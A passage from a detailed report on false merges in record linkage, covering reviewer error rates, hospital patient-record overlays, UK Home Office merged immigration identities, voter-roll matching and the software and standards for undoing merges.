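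This calculation treats the candidates as mutually exclusive, but several can be right when a file contains many duplicates. A record with five duplicates can therefore have the same perplexity as a record with one duplicate and four lookalikes. Lam and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 records, and their published match rates imply about 229,000 matching pairs, or roughly nine true matches per record.

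The test used 478,307 candidate pairs with known answers, which stood in for error-free reviewers. One design sampled 22.9% of the pairs, and a cheaper one sampled 7.2%. The last two columns below show how far each design's estimate was from the true match rate, in percentage points:

| Band | Average match probability | True match rate | Error, 22.9% sample | Error, 7.2% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
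| 1 | 0.00 | 0.2% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.0% | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 12.0% | 8.2 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 27.0% | 11.4 | 23.3 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 71.3% | 4.6 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 5.5 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 89.2% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 98.2% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 99.99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The error in the overall match rate rose from 4.24 to 9.32 points with the smaller sample. The largest errors were in bands 3 to 5, while the top three bands stayed accurate. Lam and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off because the top bands matter most for deciding which pairs to accept automatically.

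However, the sample size can't fully explain these errors. A simple random sample of 7.2% of the pairs would usually estimate the overall match rate to within about half a percentage point. The error was also almost the same in all five runs, which suggests a bias. In bands 2 to 4, the error is larger than the true match rate, so the estimates must have been too high. The errors in the separate bands add up to almost exactly the overall error, so nearly all the other estimates must also have been too high. In band 5, the cheaper design would have put the match rate at about 50% instead of 27%. An organisation that trusted such figures would underestimate the risk of doubtful merges.

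The table also shows that a poorly placed review band can miss many true matches. The matcher gave pairs in band 6 an average match probability of 0.02, yet 71% of them were true matches. If an organisation reviewed only pairs with probabilities between 0.10 and 0.95, it would automatically reject about 38,000 true matches in band 6.

Statisticians use the term "spine" for a core register that other datasets link to. For a spine, Lam and colleagues advise a low tolerance for false positives near the threshold and say that a higher tolerance for missed matches may be reasonable. The same trade-off suits permanent merges.

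### Guaranteeing a level of quality

An organisation can also decide what quality it needs and then work out how many pairs people must review. *Enabling Quality Control for Entity Resolution* (2017) proposes a method for this called HUMO. The user sets minimum levels of precision and recall, and HUMO divides the pairs between people and the machine to meet both with as little human work as possible. A risk-aware successor, *r-HUMO* (2018), aims for the same two guarantees. Its tests include a comparison with a method that can guarantee only precision and also needs people to check samples.

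Such guarantees depend on the reviewers' accuracy. Suppose an organisation with the NHS study's test file wants at least 99% precision and 98% recall. If reviewers make no mistakes, it can accept bands 9 and 10, reject bands 1 to 3, and send the rest to reviewers. They would have to judge about 251,000 pairs, or 53% of the total. New calculations from the published bands give these results:

| Share of pairs that reviewers misjudge | False pairs accepted | Precision | Recall |
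|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 850 | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 6,600 | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| 16% | 19,200 | 91.4% | 89.4% |

The last row uses a 5% error rate, roughly the rate in the 2018 experiment when reviewers saw all the data. At that rate, reviewers would approve about 5,700 false pairs, far more than the program would accept by itself in the top two bands. Reviewing more pairs would not solve this, because the same reviewers would have more chances to make mistakes.

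A guarantee of 99% precision can also be too weak for permanent merges, even if it holds. With about 227,000 accepted pairs, it allows more than 2,200 false ones, without indicating which ones they are.

### Queues that are too long to review carefully

Hospitals can have more alerts than their staff can handle. ICD10monitor's *Ten Tips for Effective Patient Identity Queue Management* describes one health system with a backlog of more than 100,000 identity errors. At another, possible overlays, in which one patient's information goes into another patient's record, rose from 2,000 to over 5,000 a week within a few months. An overlay has much the same effect as a false merge.

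A third health system reviewed about 400,000 possible overlays in a year and found 60 real ones. Rachel Podczervinski, who wrote the article, is a vice president at a company that cleans up patient records, and she recommends outsourcing this work. She doesn't name the health systems or give a source for the figures, so they are better treated as examples of what can go wrong than as typical rates.

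If these figures are right, 60 real overlays in 400,000 alerts is a precision of 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. At 30 seconds per alert, finding each one would take staff about 56 hours. A reviewer who handled 500 alerts a day would see a real overlay about once every 13 working days. Even a reviewer who judged 99% of alerts correctly would, over the year, flag about 4,000 harmless alerts as well as about 59 of the 60 real overlays.

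The article describes a tool from the records company Epic that creates an alert whenever anyone changes a patient's demographic details. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.985% of the time. Reviewers therefore probably don't read every alert carefully, although the article doesn't measure their attention or report how many real overlays they missed. Making the trigger less sensitive would shorten the queue but could also hide some real overlays.

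Approving an agent's merges could become just as routine. If 995 of every 1,000 proposals are correct, a reviewer who always clicks "approve" will be right 99.5% of the time and will let through all five false merges. Planted test cases could reveal this problem, which overall accuracy would hide. In their 2019 experiment, Kum and colleagues included six obvious pairs among each participant's 36, and excluded two of the original 122 participants for getting more than one wrong. A company could add known false merges to the approval queue and count how many its reviewers reject, as long as it made sure that none of the planted merges were carried out.

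## Wrong merges in hospitals, government records and background checks

Experiments with prepared pairs of records can measure how often a reviewer or matcher is wrong, but not what happens to the people whose records are merged. Hospitals, immigration departments and credit agencies have been merging the wrong records for years. The best-documented cases involve clerks and ordinary software, not AI agents, but they show how such errors are discovered and which effects remain after the correction.

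### Two patients in one record

Hospitals call two unmatched records of one patient duplicates, and they call a record that mixes two patients' information an overlay. According to Just and Proffitt's *Overlays*, a trade article from a consultancy that cleans up patient records, an overlay usually begins when a clerk registering a patient picks somebody else's record, changes the name or birth date to match the new patient, and adds the visit. Software can also create an overlay by automatically linking two patients' records, and this often happens with twins. Electronic Health Reporter's *Overlays*, from the same consultancy, adds that staff clearing up duplicates sometimes merge two different patients' records, which is the cause closest to an agent's work.

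The most detailed count comes from a 2017 study in the *Journal of AHIMA*, which Just and Proffitt summarise. Eight hospitals recorded 555 overlays in five years, or one per 10,734 admissions. That implies nearly 150,000 admissions per hospital each year, so "admissions" presumably includes outpatient and emergency visits. User mistakes or oversights caused 97.5% of the overlays. Registration staff found 54%, software tools such as reports of changed personal details flagged 31%, and clinicians found 6%. Some patients discovered the error when they saw another person's medical information in their online records.

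The apparent rate of such errors depends heavily on what a hospital counts and how it looks:

| What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Overlays found at eight hospitals over five years | 0.009% of admissions |
| Patient-index errors found at one hospital in six months | 0.14% of discharges (12 errors) |
| Matching errors flagged by separate software at one institution | about 1% (over 700 patients) |
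| Overlays in the consultancy's own projects, 2016 | 6.16% |

The first and last rates differ by a factor of about 660, so they can't be measures of the same thing. Just and Proffitt don't explain what the 6.16% is a share of, and hospitals that hire a clean-up firm probably have worse records than most. The second row comes from *The Untold MPI Story* (Eramo, 2020), a trade magazine article about hospitals' master patient indexes. The third comes from *4294 Patient Matching Errors and Associated Safety Events* (Greer, 2020), a preliminary abstract that does not separate duplicates from overlays. Greer's method is still instructive because Greer used an outside matcher to check the hospital's record system.

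Duplicates are much more common than the overlays hospitals detect. Just and Proffitt cite a professional association's average duplicate rate of 8 to 12%. *Matching identifiers in electronic health records* (McCoy, Wright and Kahn, 2013) found that duplicates were common at five academic medical centres, but their frequency varied widely.

### Harm to patients

The worst reported harm comes from a broader category of error than wrong merges, in which staff confuse one patient with another. ECRI (2016), a US patient-safety organisation, analysed 7,613 such cases from 181 organisations. In one case, a team did not resuscitate a patient in cardiac arrest because they were following another patient's do-not-resuscitate order. In another, staff approved a man for surgery based on the wrong patient's record, and by the next day he had died in his hospital room.

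These cases show what can happen when a doctor trusts the wrong information, but they are not a count of merged records, since a nurse who opens the wrong chart can cause the same harm. In a trade report on the ECRI analysis, AAPC writes that 13% of the errors happened at registration, where staff had created a duplicate record for an existing patient. It also notes that one mix-up can harm two people, since the patient who should have received a drug may not get it.

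Leaving a patient's duplicate records unmerged can be dangerous too. *Double trouble*, a cohort study that BMJ Group described in February 2026, compared 1,698 patients who had duplicate records with 4,388 who did not, at 12 hospitals in one US health system. Among patients with duplicates, 11% died in hospital and 46% needed intensive care, compared with 2.5% and 19% of the others. After the researchers balanced the two groups on recorded characteristics and adjusted for further differences, patients with duplicates were still almost five times as likely to die.

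Duplicates probably did not cause most of the 8.5-point difference in deaths. The researchers could not account for patients' number of diagnoses or previous visits, and each visit is another chance to create a duplicate. A patient who arrives unconscious is also harder to identify and more likely to die. An earlier study at Children's Medical Center Dallas found that duplicates had affected clinical care in 4% of confirmed cases, which is less than half of that difference, although a children's hospital is a poor comparison for adult inpatients.

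Still, a doctor who can't see an allergy listed in a patient's second record may prescribe the wrong drug. A missed match can therefore do more harm in a hospital than in the sales department with two J. Smiths. A link that lets the doctor open both records would reduce this risk without merging them.

### What a repair costs

Articles about patient records often repeat the story of twin girls whose overlaid record took 16 staff members three months to correct. Just and Proffitt tell it without naming the hospital, the year or a source, so it is best treated as a trade anecdote. The 16 people probably each had some part in the repair rather than working on it full time, which would have taken about 8,300 hours. The hospital also lost nearly $43,000 because it couldn't establish which girl had received which care before the insurer's 90-day billing deadline.

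Other figures suggest that the twins were an extreme case. The eight hospitals fully corrected most of their overlays within 30 days of finding them, though they struggled to send bills within 90 days. In Eramo's article, staff at one hospital estimated that an index error took an average of 10 hours to fix, so at $85 an hour the 12 errors cost $10,200. That average covers several kinds of error, and an overlay is likely to take longer than a duplicate because someone must decide which patient each item belongs to.

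Another popular figure is that patient identification errors cause a third of denied insurance claims and cost US healthcare more than $6 billion a year. Eramo attributes it to a Black Book Research survey, but uses a broader description: claims denied because of inaccurate patient "identification or information". That could include a mistyped policy number, so the figure is little help in estimating the cost of false merges.

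### Merged identities at the Home Office

The UK Home Office stores immigration identities in the Person Centric Data Platform, which officials consult through a tool called Atlas. A minister's answer, reproduced in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Southwark asks about errors in immigration data systems* (2024), defines a merged identity as a single "identity island" containing data from two or more people. In entity resolution terms, an identity island is a cluster and a merged identity is a false merge.

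*Users report Home Office system providing wrong person's immigration details* (Trendall, 2022) describes a letter from the3million, a group that campaigns for EU citizens in the UK, about people who had logged in to prove their immigration status and seen somebody else's. In January 2024, the Home Office changed the database to make it more accurate. According to a law firm's press release in Garden Court Chambers' *Greg Ó Ceallaigh KC and Alex Schymyck successfully represent innocent man* (2025), a leaked document showed that the change harmed thousands of people because of errors already in the data.

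Official and leaked counts use different units:

| Date | Number affected | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | more than 76,000 | people, from leaked documents |
| May 2024 | about 46,000, with over 13,000 already resolved | records with an identity issue |
| March 2026 | fewer than about 9,000 | records that could have a mixed identity |

The first figure comes from *More than 76,000 migrants affected by Home Office database fiasco*, an investigation by Dyer, Taylor and Syal for *The Guardian*. It may be double the number of errors found. Biometric Update's *UK struggles with biometric border crossing software* reports that a detection tool had flagged more than 38,000 errors, each affecting at least two people. The total would be too low if some errors involved three people or the tool missed some, and too high if some flags were false alarms.

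The second figure is from a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Immigration* (2024), which put the problem at 0.02% of records. The third is calculated from a minister's letter of March 2026. According to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Migration & Citizenship* (2026), under 0.004% of over 220 million identity records could be affected. If both ministers counted the same thing, the number of affected records fell by about 80% in two years.

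The percentages make the problem look smaller than it may feel to migrants, because the database holds identities from many years of applications. Its total of 220 million is more than three times the UK population. the3million's *eVisa Problems* (2026) quotes court evidence that 11 to 12 million people hold an eVisa, the online proof of immigration status. If all 9,000 affected records belonged to different eVisa holders, the rate among them would be about 0.08%, or 20 times the official figure.

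### Seven months shut out of the country

One man's case shows how hard it can be to correct a false match. When he tried to fly home to the UK after a short holiday, officials told him that he had been deported years earlier after a series of crimes. Another man with a similar name, date of birth and nationality had committed them. The Home Office at first accepted that it had probably confused the two files and told him to wait while it separated them. It then reversed its position, apparently because of a photograph in the other file, and told him that he was the deported man using a false identity.

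A second look made matters worse because the deported man really had used false identities, so officials could explain away any difference between the two files. A conflicting name or birth date, which would normally count against a match, looked like further deception. The innocent man's lawyers eventually disproved the match with evidence from outside the files, which showed that their client had been attending university and going to the gym and local shops while the other man was in prison or immigration detention.

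The Home Office accepted its error after his lawyers went to court, and he returned after nearly seven months. He is seeking damages for the separation from his family. His lawyers consider the new database the likely cause, but the investigation was still under way when they wrote.

A false merge can also expose private information. The Independent reported that the Home Office had mixed up the records of a Canadian woman and a Russian woman. When the Russian woman had trouble re-entering the UK after Christmas, border staff told her details of the Canadian's immigration history, even though she was trying to explain the mistake. The Home Office had promised to answer the Canadian's formal complaint within 20 working days, but by March she had heard nothing. A charity helped to resolve the problem, but separating the records could not undo the disclosure.

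### eVisas and the route to a correction

Paper immigration documents for most migrants expired at the end of 2024. Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors* explains that the online system recalculates a person's status for each check by searching dozens of databases. An employer may therefore see a wrong status even if an earlier check was correct.

Court evidence reported by Computer Weekly covers 116,011 eVisa enquiries between April and October 2025. Of these, 81,461, or about 11,600 a month, involved an error that the Home Office had to address. the3million's *eVisa problems 2026 Q2* (2026) reproduces official counts of 64,778 corrected errors from September 2025 to May 2026, or about 7,200 a month. Both series cover every kind of error, including wrong names and out-of-date travel documents, so they can't show how many people saw someone else's data.

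The minister's letter gives targets of five working days to correct a straightforward eVisa error and 15 for a complex one, and the Home Office met them in over 97% of cases in February 2026. The Canadian woman waited longer, but even a few days can matter. In the Administrative Court's *R (BSC and Suarez) v SSHD* (2026), the judge accepted that eVisa mistakes cause "real hardship". They can stop people from working, renting a home, opening a bank account or getting free healthcare. The court still ruled that the government could lawfully issue eVisas without any backup document. Open Rights Group's *Civil society organisations call for ICO to be investigated over eVisas* mentions a man who became homeless because of an eVisa error, though the group only heard of the case and gives no details.

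Identity systems were still confusing twins in 2026. Sky TG24's *Visto elettronico, scambiata per la gemella resta bloccata in Spagna* (2026) reports that Nadia Webb could not board a flight from Spain because the eVisa system had confused her with her twin. The government called the case rare, but other twins had already reported the same fault. A month earlier, ElHuffPost's *Una británica, retenida en un aeropuerto por estar 'ilegalmente' en Europa* (2026) reported that the EU's new biometric border system had confused a British woman with her identical twin. Biometrics add less evidence than usual in such cases, because being twins explains both the similar faces and the matching surnames and birth dates.

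A system also needs a working way to report errors. In November 2026, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reprimanded the Home Office over a border watchlist system called Helios. The case concerned inaccurate records in general, not merged identities. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. Helios draws on records owned by other bodies, so border staff had to ask each owner to fix its data, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026). But the Home Office launched Helios in October 2024 without a system for making those requests and told staff not to include personal information when they reported an error, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed fixing.

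In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. Border officers got a temporary reporting system in October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026, officers had raised over 6,500 incidents and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. An agent that writes to several connected databases could leave people in the same position if nobody has the authority to correct all the databases.

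Staff at Australia's Medicare call a record "intertwined" when two people, often with similar names and birth dates, share it. The country's privacy regulator has described cases in which an intertwined record sent one person's Medicare data to another person's online health record.

### When a match triggers an action

Some organisations act on a match as if it were certain, without ever merging the records. The Interstate Crosscheck programme, run from Kansas, looked for people registered to vote in more than one US state. In 2017 it compared 98 million registrations from 28 states and returned 7.2 million as potential duplicates. It flagged two registrations if the first name, last name and birth date matched, even when the last four digits of the Social Security numbers did not.

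Many people with the same common name also share a birth date by chance. Suppose 10,000 voters are named James Smith and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years. Of the roughly 50 million possible pairs, about 2,280 would share a birth date. For a name with only 100 voters, the expected number is 0.2. A matching rule that works in one county can therefore fail badly across 28 states.

Crosscheck left states to decide whether to remove voters. A 2013 report from Virginia documented a 75% false-positive rate, and New Hampshire spent 817 hours over nearly a year checking its 2017 results. In Ada County, Idaho, officials used the list to remove 766 voters, none of whom was a duplicate. Kansas suspended the programme in 2019 to settle a lawsuit.

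Correct matches could also lead to wrongful removals. In *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Goel and colleagues used Iowa data to estimate the effects of a proposal to cancel the older of two matching registrations. They estimated that it could impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented, even after false matches were removed. Someone who has moved may be registered twice but vote only once, using the older registration. Under Tepping's cost model, the policy makes sense only if preventing one double vote is worth impeding about 300 legitimate ones. Similarly, an agent that correctly matches two customer records must still decide which address to keep.

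Since 2025, US states have been able to check their voter rolls in bulk against SAVE, a federal system built to verify immigrants' eligibility for benefits. In October 2025, Texas announced that a check of over 18 million voters had flagged 2,724 as potential noncitizens. SAVE can identify the right person but return the wrong citizenship status, because federal records don't always show that an immigrant has become a citizen. In Texas, flagged voters who don't prove citizenship within 30 days of a notice lose their registration. They can get it back by supplying proof later, but perhaps not in time for the next election.

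British banks had similar problems with immigration checks. Statewatch's *The hostile environment confuses unlawful with undocumented with disastrous consequences* reports that up to 10% of the check results in 2016 were wrong, and that officials sometimes recorded a change of status months late. The Register's *Blighty's Home Office database blunders will deprive hundreds of GB driving licences* (2016) reported that data errors had deprived hundreds of people of a bank account or a driving licence.

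The US Supreme Court considered the difference between storing a match and acting on it in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011, and the dealer ran a credit check. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and its report included an alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The dealer refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car in her own name.

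The lawsuit covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months at issue. The court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 had suffered the concrete harm needed to sue over the misleading alerts. It compared the other alerts to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. The distinction resembles the one between a provisional link and an action based on it, but a stored alert can cause harm once the person it describes applies for a loan.

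### Who bears the errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, tested a version of the Fellegi-Sunter method on four collections of Indiana health and death records. They compared its decisions with human judgements on 62,000 pairs. Each range below covers all the groups and collections tested:

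| Grouped by | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Age | above 0.88 | 0.70–0.97 |
| Sex | 0.80–0.98 | 0.76–0.98 |
| Race | 0.85–0.98 | 0.85–0.99 |
| Ethnicity | 0.88–0.99 | 0.85–0.99 |

The paper's abstract gives the lowest recall for any racial group as 0.85, but its main text gives 0.58. The 0.58 figure can't be right, because even with the highest precision reported, it would produce an F1 of about 0.73, and the paper's lowest F1 for any racial group is 0.85.

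Precision matters most for permanent merges. At a precision of 0.80, one declared match in five is false. But the statistically significant gaps that Barboi and colleagues describe are mainly between collections of records, rather than between racial groups within a collection. The program did worse on newborn screening records than on the statewide patient network for Asian, Black and White patients. This is stronger evidence that poor data causes errors than that the program treats racial groups differently.

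The study could also have missed some of the inequality it was designed to measure. It assigned a pair to a racial group only if both records gave the same race, which excluded pairs with missing or conflicting entries from that comparison. Performance varied most among pairs like these. One collection also had only 30 Native American pairs and another had 47, too few for a useful estimate.

Crosscheck provides more direct evidence of an unequal burden, because it relied heavily on names. An analysis by the Center for American Progress Action Fund, an advocacy group, found that half of people in communities of colour had a common surname, compared with 30% of white people. Black voters were overrepresented on the flagged lists by 45%, Asian voters by 31% and Hispanic voters by 24%, while white voters were underrepresented by 8%. Not all flagged voters were removed, so these figures measure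 exposure to the risk of removal, not votes lost.

People also differ in how much depends on a record and how easily they can get it fixed. A British citizen with a passport doesn't need an eVisa to start a job, but a migrant may have no other proof of the right to work. The man shut out of the UK needed help from a legal team, and the Canadian woman needed help from a charity. An agent's designer who counts only complaints will miss people who have no such help.

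### Errors that nobody counted

Every count of wrong merges leaves out the ones nobody noticed. The number of overlays at the eight hospitals rose over five years, which the study attributed partly to the health system's growth and partly to better detection. Just and Proffitt say that the longer an overlay goes unnoticed, the less likely anyone is to find it. The repair times therefore come disproportionately from errors that staff caught early, before much new information had accumulated in the wrong record.

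Immigration figures have the same gap. The Home Office's monthly series counts errors the department has corrected, and the3million's log contains 917 reports since April 2024. The group estimates that 500 people have an unreported problem for each one who contacts it. That would mean nearly 460,000 people, but Computer Weekly's article gives no basis for the multiplier.

The available rates also have the wrong denominators for judging an agent. Hospitals report errors per admission and the Home Office reports them per stored record, but a designer needs to know the share of merges that were wrong. The eight hospitals' low rate of one in 10,734 offers little reassurance, because most of those admissions probably involved no difficult match and the clerk could ask the patient for a birth date, which an agent working through old records cannot do.

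Users caused nearly all the overlays at the eight hospitals, and in the 2026 letter the minister attributed mixed identities mostly to human error or biometric similarity, so these cases don't show that automation makes more mistakes than people. The larger danger with automation may be that one mistake can affect many more people. A clerk who picks the wrong record usually affects two patients, whereas a single change to the Home Office database reportedly affected thousands of people.

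## What it takes to undo a merge

Undoing a false merge requires working out what each record would contain now if the merge had never happened. A backup from before the merge gives only part of the answer, because it lacks the doctor visits or customer orders recorded after the merge but before anyone noticed the mistake.

### Two patients and a blood test

Suppose a hospital has records for two men called John Smith:

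| | Record 101 | Record 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 12 June 1945 | 12 June 1946 |
| Address | 4 Oak Road | blank |
| Allergy | penicillin | blank |
| Results | two blood tests | one X-ray |

On 1 March, a clerk merges record 101 into record 102. The software keeps 102's birth date, fills 102's blank fields from 101, and redirects the two blood tests to 102. Record 101 goes out of use. On 10 March, a new blood test arrives for patient 102. On 20 March, staff realise that the two records belong to different people.

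The hospital needs a complete copy of both original records, because the merged record no longer contains the 1945 birth date. It also needs to know the source of each value in the merged record and whether anyone has edited it since. If a clerk corrected the address to 14 Oak Road on 15 March, restoring the old copy would bring back the wrong address. The software can detect such edits by comparing each field's current value with its value just after the merge. It can restore both old values if the two match, but otherwise somebody has to decide which patient the edit was for.

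All three old results now refer to 102, so the software also needs a list of the ones it redirected. The list should also include anything the software deleted. For example, if both men had a flu vaccination on the same day, the merge may have removed one of the entries as a duplicate.

The hospital needs to know which rule, match score and evidence led to the merge so it can find related mistakes, although it could restore the old data without this information. If a faulty rule caused the merge, staff can look up every other merge that rule produced. Some later merges may also depend on this one. If the software added record 103 to the merged record because both had the address 4 Oak Road, the reason for that match no longer holds when the address goes back to record 101.

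None of this shows whose blood test arrived on 10 March. The result is in neither of the old records, and the number 102 on the report doesn't identify the patient, because the hospital had retired 101 and would have used 102 for either man. Even the birth date on the sample could mislead, if a printer copied it from the merged record. Staff would have to find out who ordered the test, or which man came to the appointment. If they can't, the safest course is to assign the result to neither patient and test both again.

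The hospital can make this easier by recording how each new entry was made, including the appointment, who made the entry and the original message. Suppose the laboratory had sent the result under the old number, 101, and the hospital's software had changed the number to 102 on arrival. The original message would then be good evidence that the test belonged to the first man.

### What existing software keeps

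The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Duplicate Record Merge* (1998), a user manual revised in September 2026, warns hospital staff that "there is no automated way to 'un-do' the merge". Before merging two records, the software saves an image of both, including their references to other files. But the manual states that the image is for archiving, because the database's changing structure makes restoration difficult. Hospitals can also print a summary of each record. The backups are meant to show what information was available when doctors made earlier decisions.

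A false merge therefore needs manual repair. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the health service of the Department of Veterans Affairs, calls a change that turns one patient's record into another's a "catastrophic edit". VHA's staff brochure *Master Patient Index* (2008) lists insufficient review of records before a merge as one of the most common causes. A national team handles these errors as its highest priority, and the department issued a directive on repairing them in November 2022. Repairs at other hospitals have taken from several hours to several months.

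A common standard could make merges easier to reverse, but the current draft from HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data, makes most of the necessary record-keeping optional. *Patient Merge* (2021), which describes the merge operation in HL7's FHIR standard, requires a server to redirect everything that refers to the old patient record. The server should also record that the merge happened, but it may choose whether to list all the redirected items for "a potential un-merge operation". It may also delete the old record and remove duplicate clinical data. A hospital could therefore follow the draft exactly and still be unable to tell which blood tests had belonged to record 101.

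The draft is at maturity level 0, the lowest, and HL7 is still asking software developers for comments. One open question is whether a server should reject new data that arrives under the retired number or assign it to the surviving patient. Rejecting the data would alert the sender to the merge. Reassigning it automatically is more convenient, but destroys useful evidence unless the server keeps the number the sender used.

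HAPI FHIR, a widely used open-source server, goes further than the standard and has an undo function for merges. It originally worked only on patient records, but in January 2026 the developer mrdnctrk (2026) proposed extending it to any type of record, such as those for doctors and organisations. Fire Arrow's *Restores references from target back to source* describes a related function that points redirected references back to the original record. This would return the two old blood tests to record 101, but the test of 10 March would stay with 102 because its reference never pointed to 101.

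Aidbox's *Merging and Unmerging Records* describes a more complete process for another FHIR server. Each merge produces a log of every change, along with the match weight. Before reversing a merge, the user can preview encounters, such as appointments, created after it. The user then assigns each encounter to a patient. The software restores the deleted record from the log, redirects the references and marks the two patients as non-duplicates.

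This handles the blood test well if it belongs to a listed appointment. But the preview contains only encounters, and the documentation doesn't explain how users would find a result that an outside laboratory sent separately. It also doesn't explain what happens to a field that somebody edited after the merge, such as the corrected address.

Health Samurai, the company behind Aidbox, argues in a separate design article that an unmerge can't be a simple undo command, because organisations have different retention rules, audit duties and outside systems. In its design, the user's software sends a full plan of how the records should look after the split. The server checks that nobody has changed the records since the plan was made, then applies all of the plan or none of it. This takes more work than an undo command, but it ensures that someone decides which record new data, such as a blood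 test, belongs in.

### Delays before a merge

The Department of Veterans Affairs has no automatic way to undo a merge of patient records, so it relies on several checks beforehand. A reviewer compares the two records, then staff from the laboratory, pharmacy and radiology departments may check their own data. If any of them decides that the patients are different, the merge stops. Otherwise, someone must still approve the pair as a separate step.

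Under a technical manual that the Department of Veterans Affairs revised in December 2010, the default is five days for the specialist reviewers and five more between the final verification and the merge. Each hospital can set either period to between 0 and 30 days, so it can remove the delay entirely.

The specialist check has a gap because a department reviews a pair of records only if both contain data in its area. Fewer departments therefore check pairs with less overlap. If one John Smith has only blood tests and the other has only an X-ray, neither the laboratory nor radiology would see the pair.

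In the user manual, the Department of Veterans Affairs demonstrates how to verify a duplicate with two fictitious veterans, J.M. and John Mark, whose records show why careful review is needed. Their birth dates are exactly a year apart, and their Social Security numbers differ only in the order of the last two digits. The first record lists army service from 1965 to 1970, and the second from 1966 to 1986. The records might well describe one man whose details somebody mistyped, but a reviewer would want to know why the second has 15 more years of service.

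Volunteer-edited public databases handle merges differently. MusicBrainz, an encyclopedia of recorded music, puts proposed merges to a vote, normally for seven days. A merge that nobody opposes goes ahead, so the delay helps only if other editors review the proposal. Wikidata, the database that supports Wikipedia, lets an editor merge two entries immediately. It keeps the history of both and turns the old entry into a redirect, so another editor can restore it. Both approaches make sense, but an agent used to merging immediately, as Wikidata allows, would be dangerous in a hospital where nobody could reverse its merges.

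### Storing links instead

A hospital can avoid much of this work by keeping both records and storing a link between them. An older HL7 standard has separate messages for linking and unlinking patients, and HL7 specifies that linked records should remain distinct. The hospital can undo a false link by removing it, because both birth dates, the address and the old results are still in their original places.

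The Veterans Health Administration merges duplicate records within one hospital, but links a patient's records at different hospitals through a national index, which had over 15 million entries in 2008. Each patient has a national number that a doctor can use to see data from every linked hospital. If the index wrongly links a man in Seattle to a man in Boston, a blood test done in Boston still goes into the Boston hospital's record, so nobody has to work out whose test it was when the link is corrected.

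Links lose this advantage if new data always goes into one preferred record. Medplum, which makes software for healthcare developers, recommends keeping the original records but marking all except one as inactive. If the hospital then files every new result under the active record, the test of 10 March is just as hard to assign as after the merge. A link stays easy to reverse only if doctors or their software choose an original record for each new entry, even if they read the data in a combined view.

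Links make reading slower, since software must combine several records whenever a doctor opens a patient's file. The software can save a combined copy for speed, as long as it can rebuild that copy when a link changes. A merge makes later reading simpler, but HL7 warns that redirecting references may take considerable time, and that the affected data may be unreliable until the work is complete. HL7 also defines merging as non-idempotent, which means that sending the same request twice may not have the same effect as sending it once. An agent that loses its connection during a merge should therefore find out what happened before it tries again.

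A reversible merge needs copies of both originals and a log of every redirected reference, so merging saves less storage than it seems to. The real saving comes from deleting that information, which also makes the merge permanent.

Privacy can be a reason to link records or to merge them. If a hospital links two records, it can keep separate access rules for each, so a billing clerk who can see one doesn't automatically see the other. But linking also keeps old addresses and duplicate personal details that a merge could delete. The history needed to undo a merge retains these details too, so the hospital must decide how long to keep it. Once it deletes the history, it can no longer undo the merge.

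### Revising clusters as records arrive

If the original records are still available, software can also correct its own earlier matches. *Incremental Record Linkage* (Gruenheid, Dong and Srivastava, 2014) describes methods that can merge two clusters, split one, or move records between them when new records arrive, without redoing the matching for the whole database.

A program can compare possible groupings by giving each a score. For every pair of records, it adds 1 minus their similarity if they are in the same cluster, or their similarity if they are in different clusters. A low score means that similar records are together and dissimilar ones are apart.

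Suppose records A and B have a similarity of 0.6. Keeping them together costs 0.4 and separating them costs 0.6, so the program puts them together. Then record C arrives, with a similarity of 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B:

| Grouping | Cost |
|---|---|
| A with C, B separate | 0.8 |
| A with B, C separate | 1.4 |
| All together | 1.4 |
| All separate | 1.6 |
| B with C, A separate | 2.4 |

The best choice now is to separate A from B and group it with C. A program that can only add new records to existing clusters would have to choose between two groupings that each have a penalty of 1.4. Both keep A with B, even though C provides the evidence that this merge was a mistake.

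Gruenheid and colleagues tested this way of updating clusters on real and synthetic data and found it much faster than starting again, with no loss of quality. *Incremental Multi-source Entity Resolution for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Saeedi, Peukert and Rahm, 2020) describes a method that regroups new records together with nearby existing ones. It matched the quality of processing all the records at once, and the order in which records arrived did not affect the result. This improves on permanent merging, where the records that arrive first can determine which records are joined.

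But these experiments measured the quality of the clusters, not the effects of changing them. Moving A in a research database just changes a label, but doctors in a hospital who opened A may have been seeing B's allergies for a month. Even if the program finds the mistake and corrects the grouping, somebody still has to check what happened while the records were merged.

### Keeping a corrected split

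A matcher can also reverse a correction. Suppose it gives two patient records a match probability of 0.97 because their surname, birth date and address agree. A reviewer phones the household, learns that the patients are twins, and separates the records. That night, the matcher compares the records again. It has no field for what the reviewer learned, so it gives the same score and merges them again.

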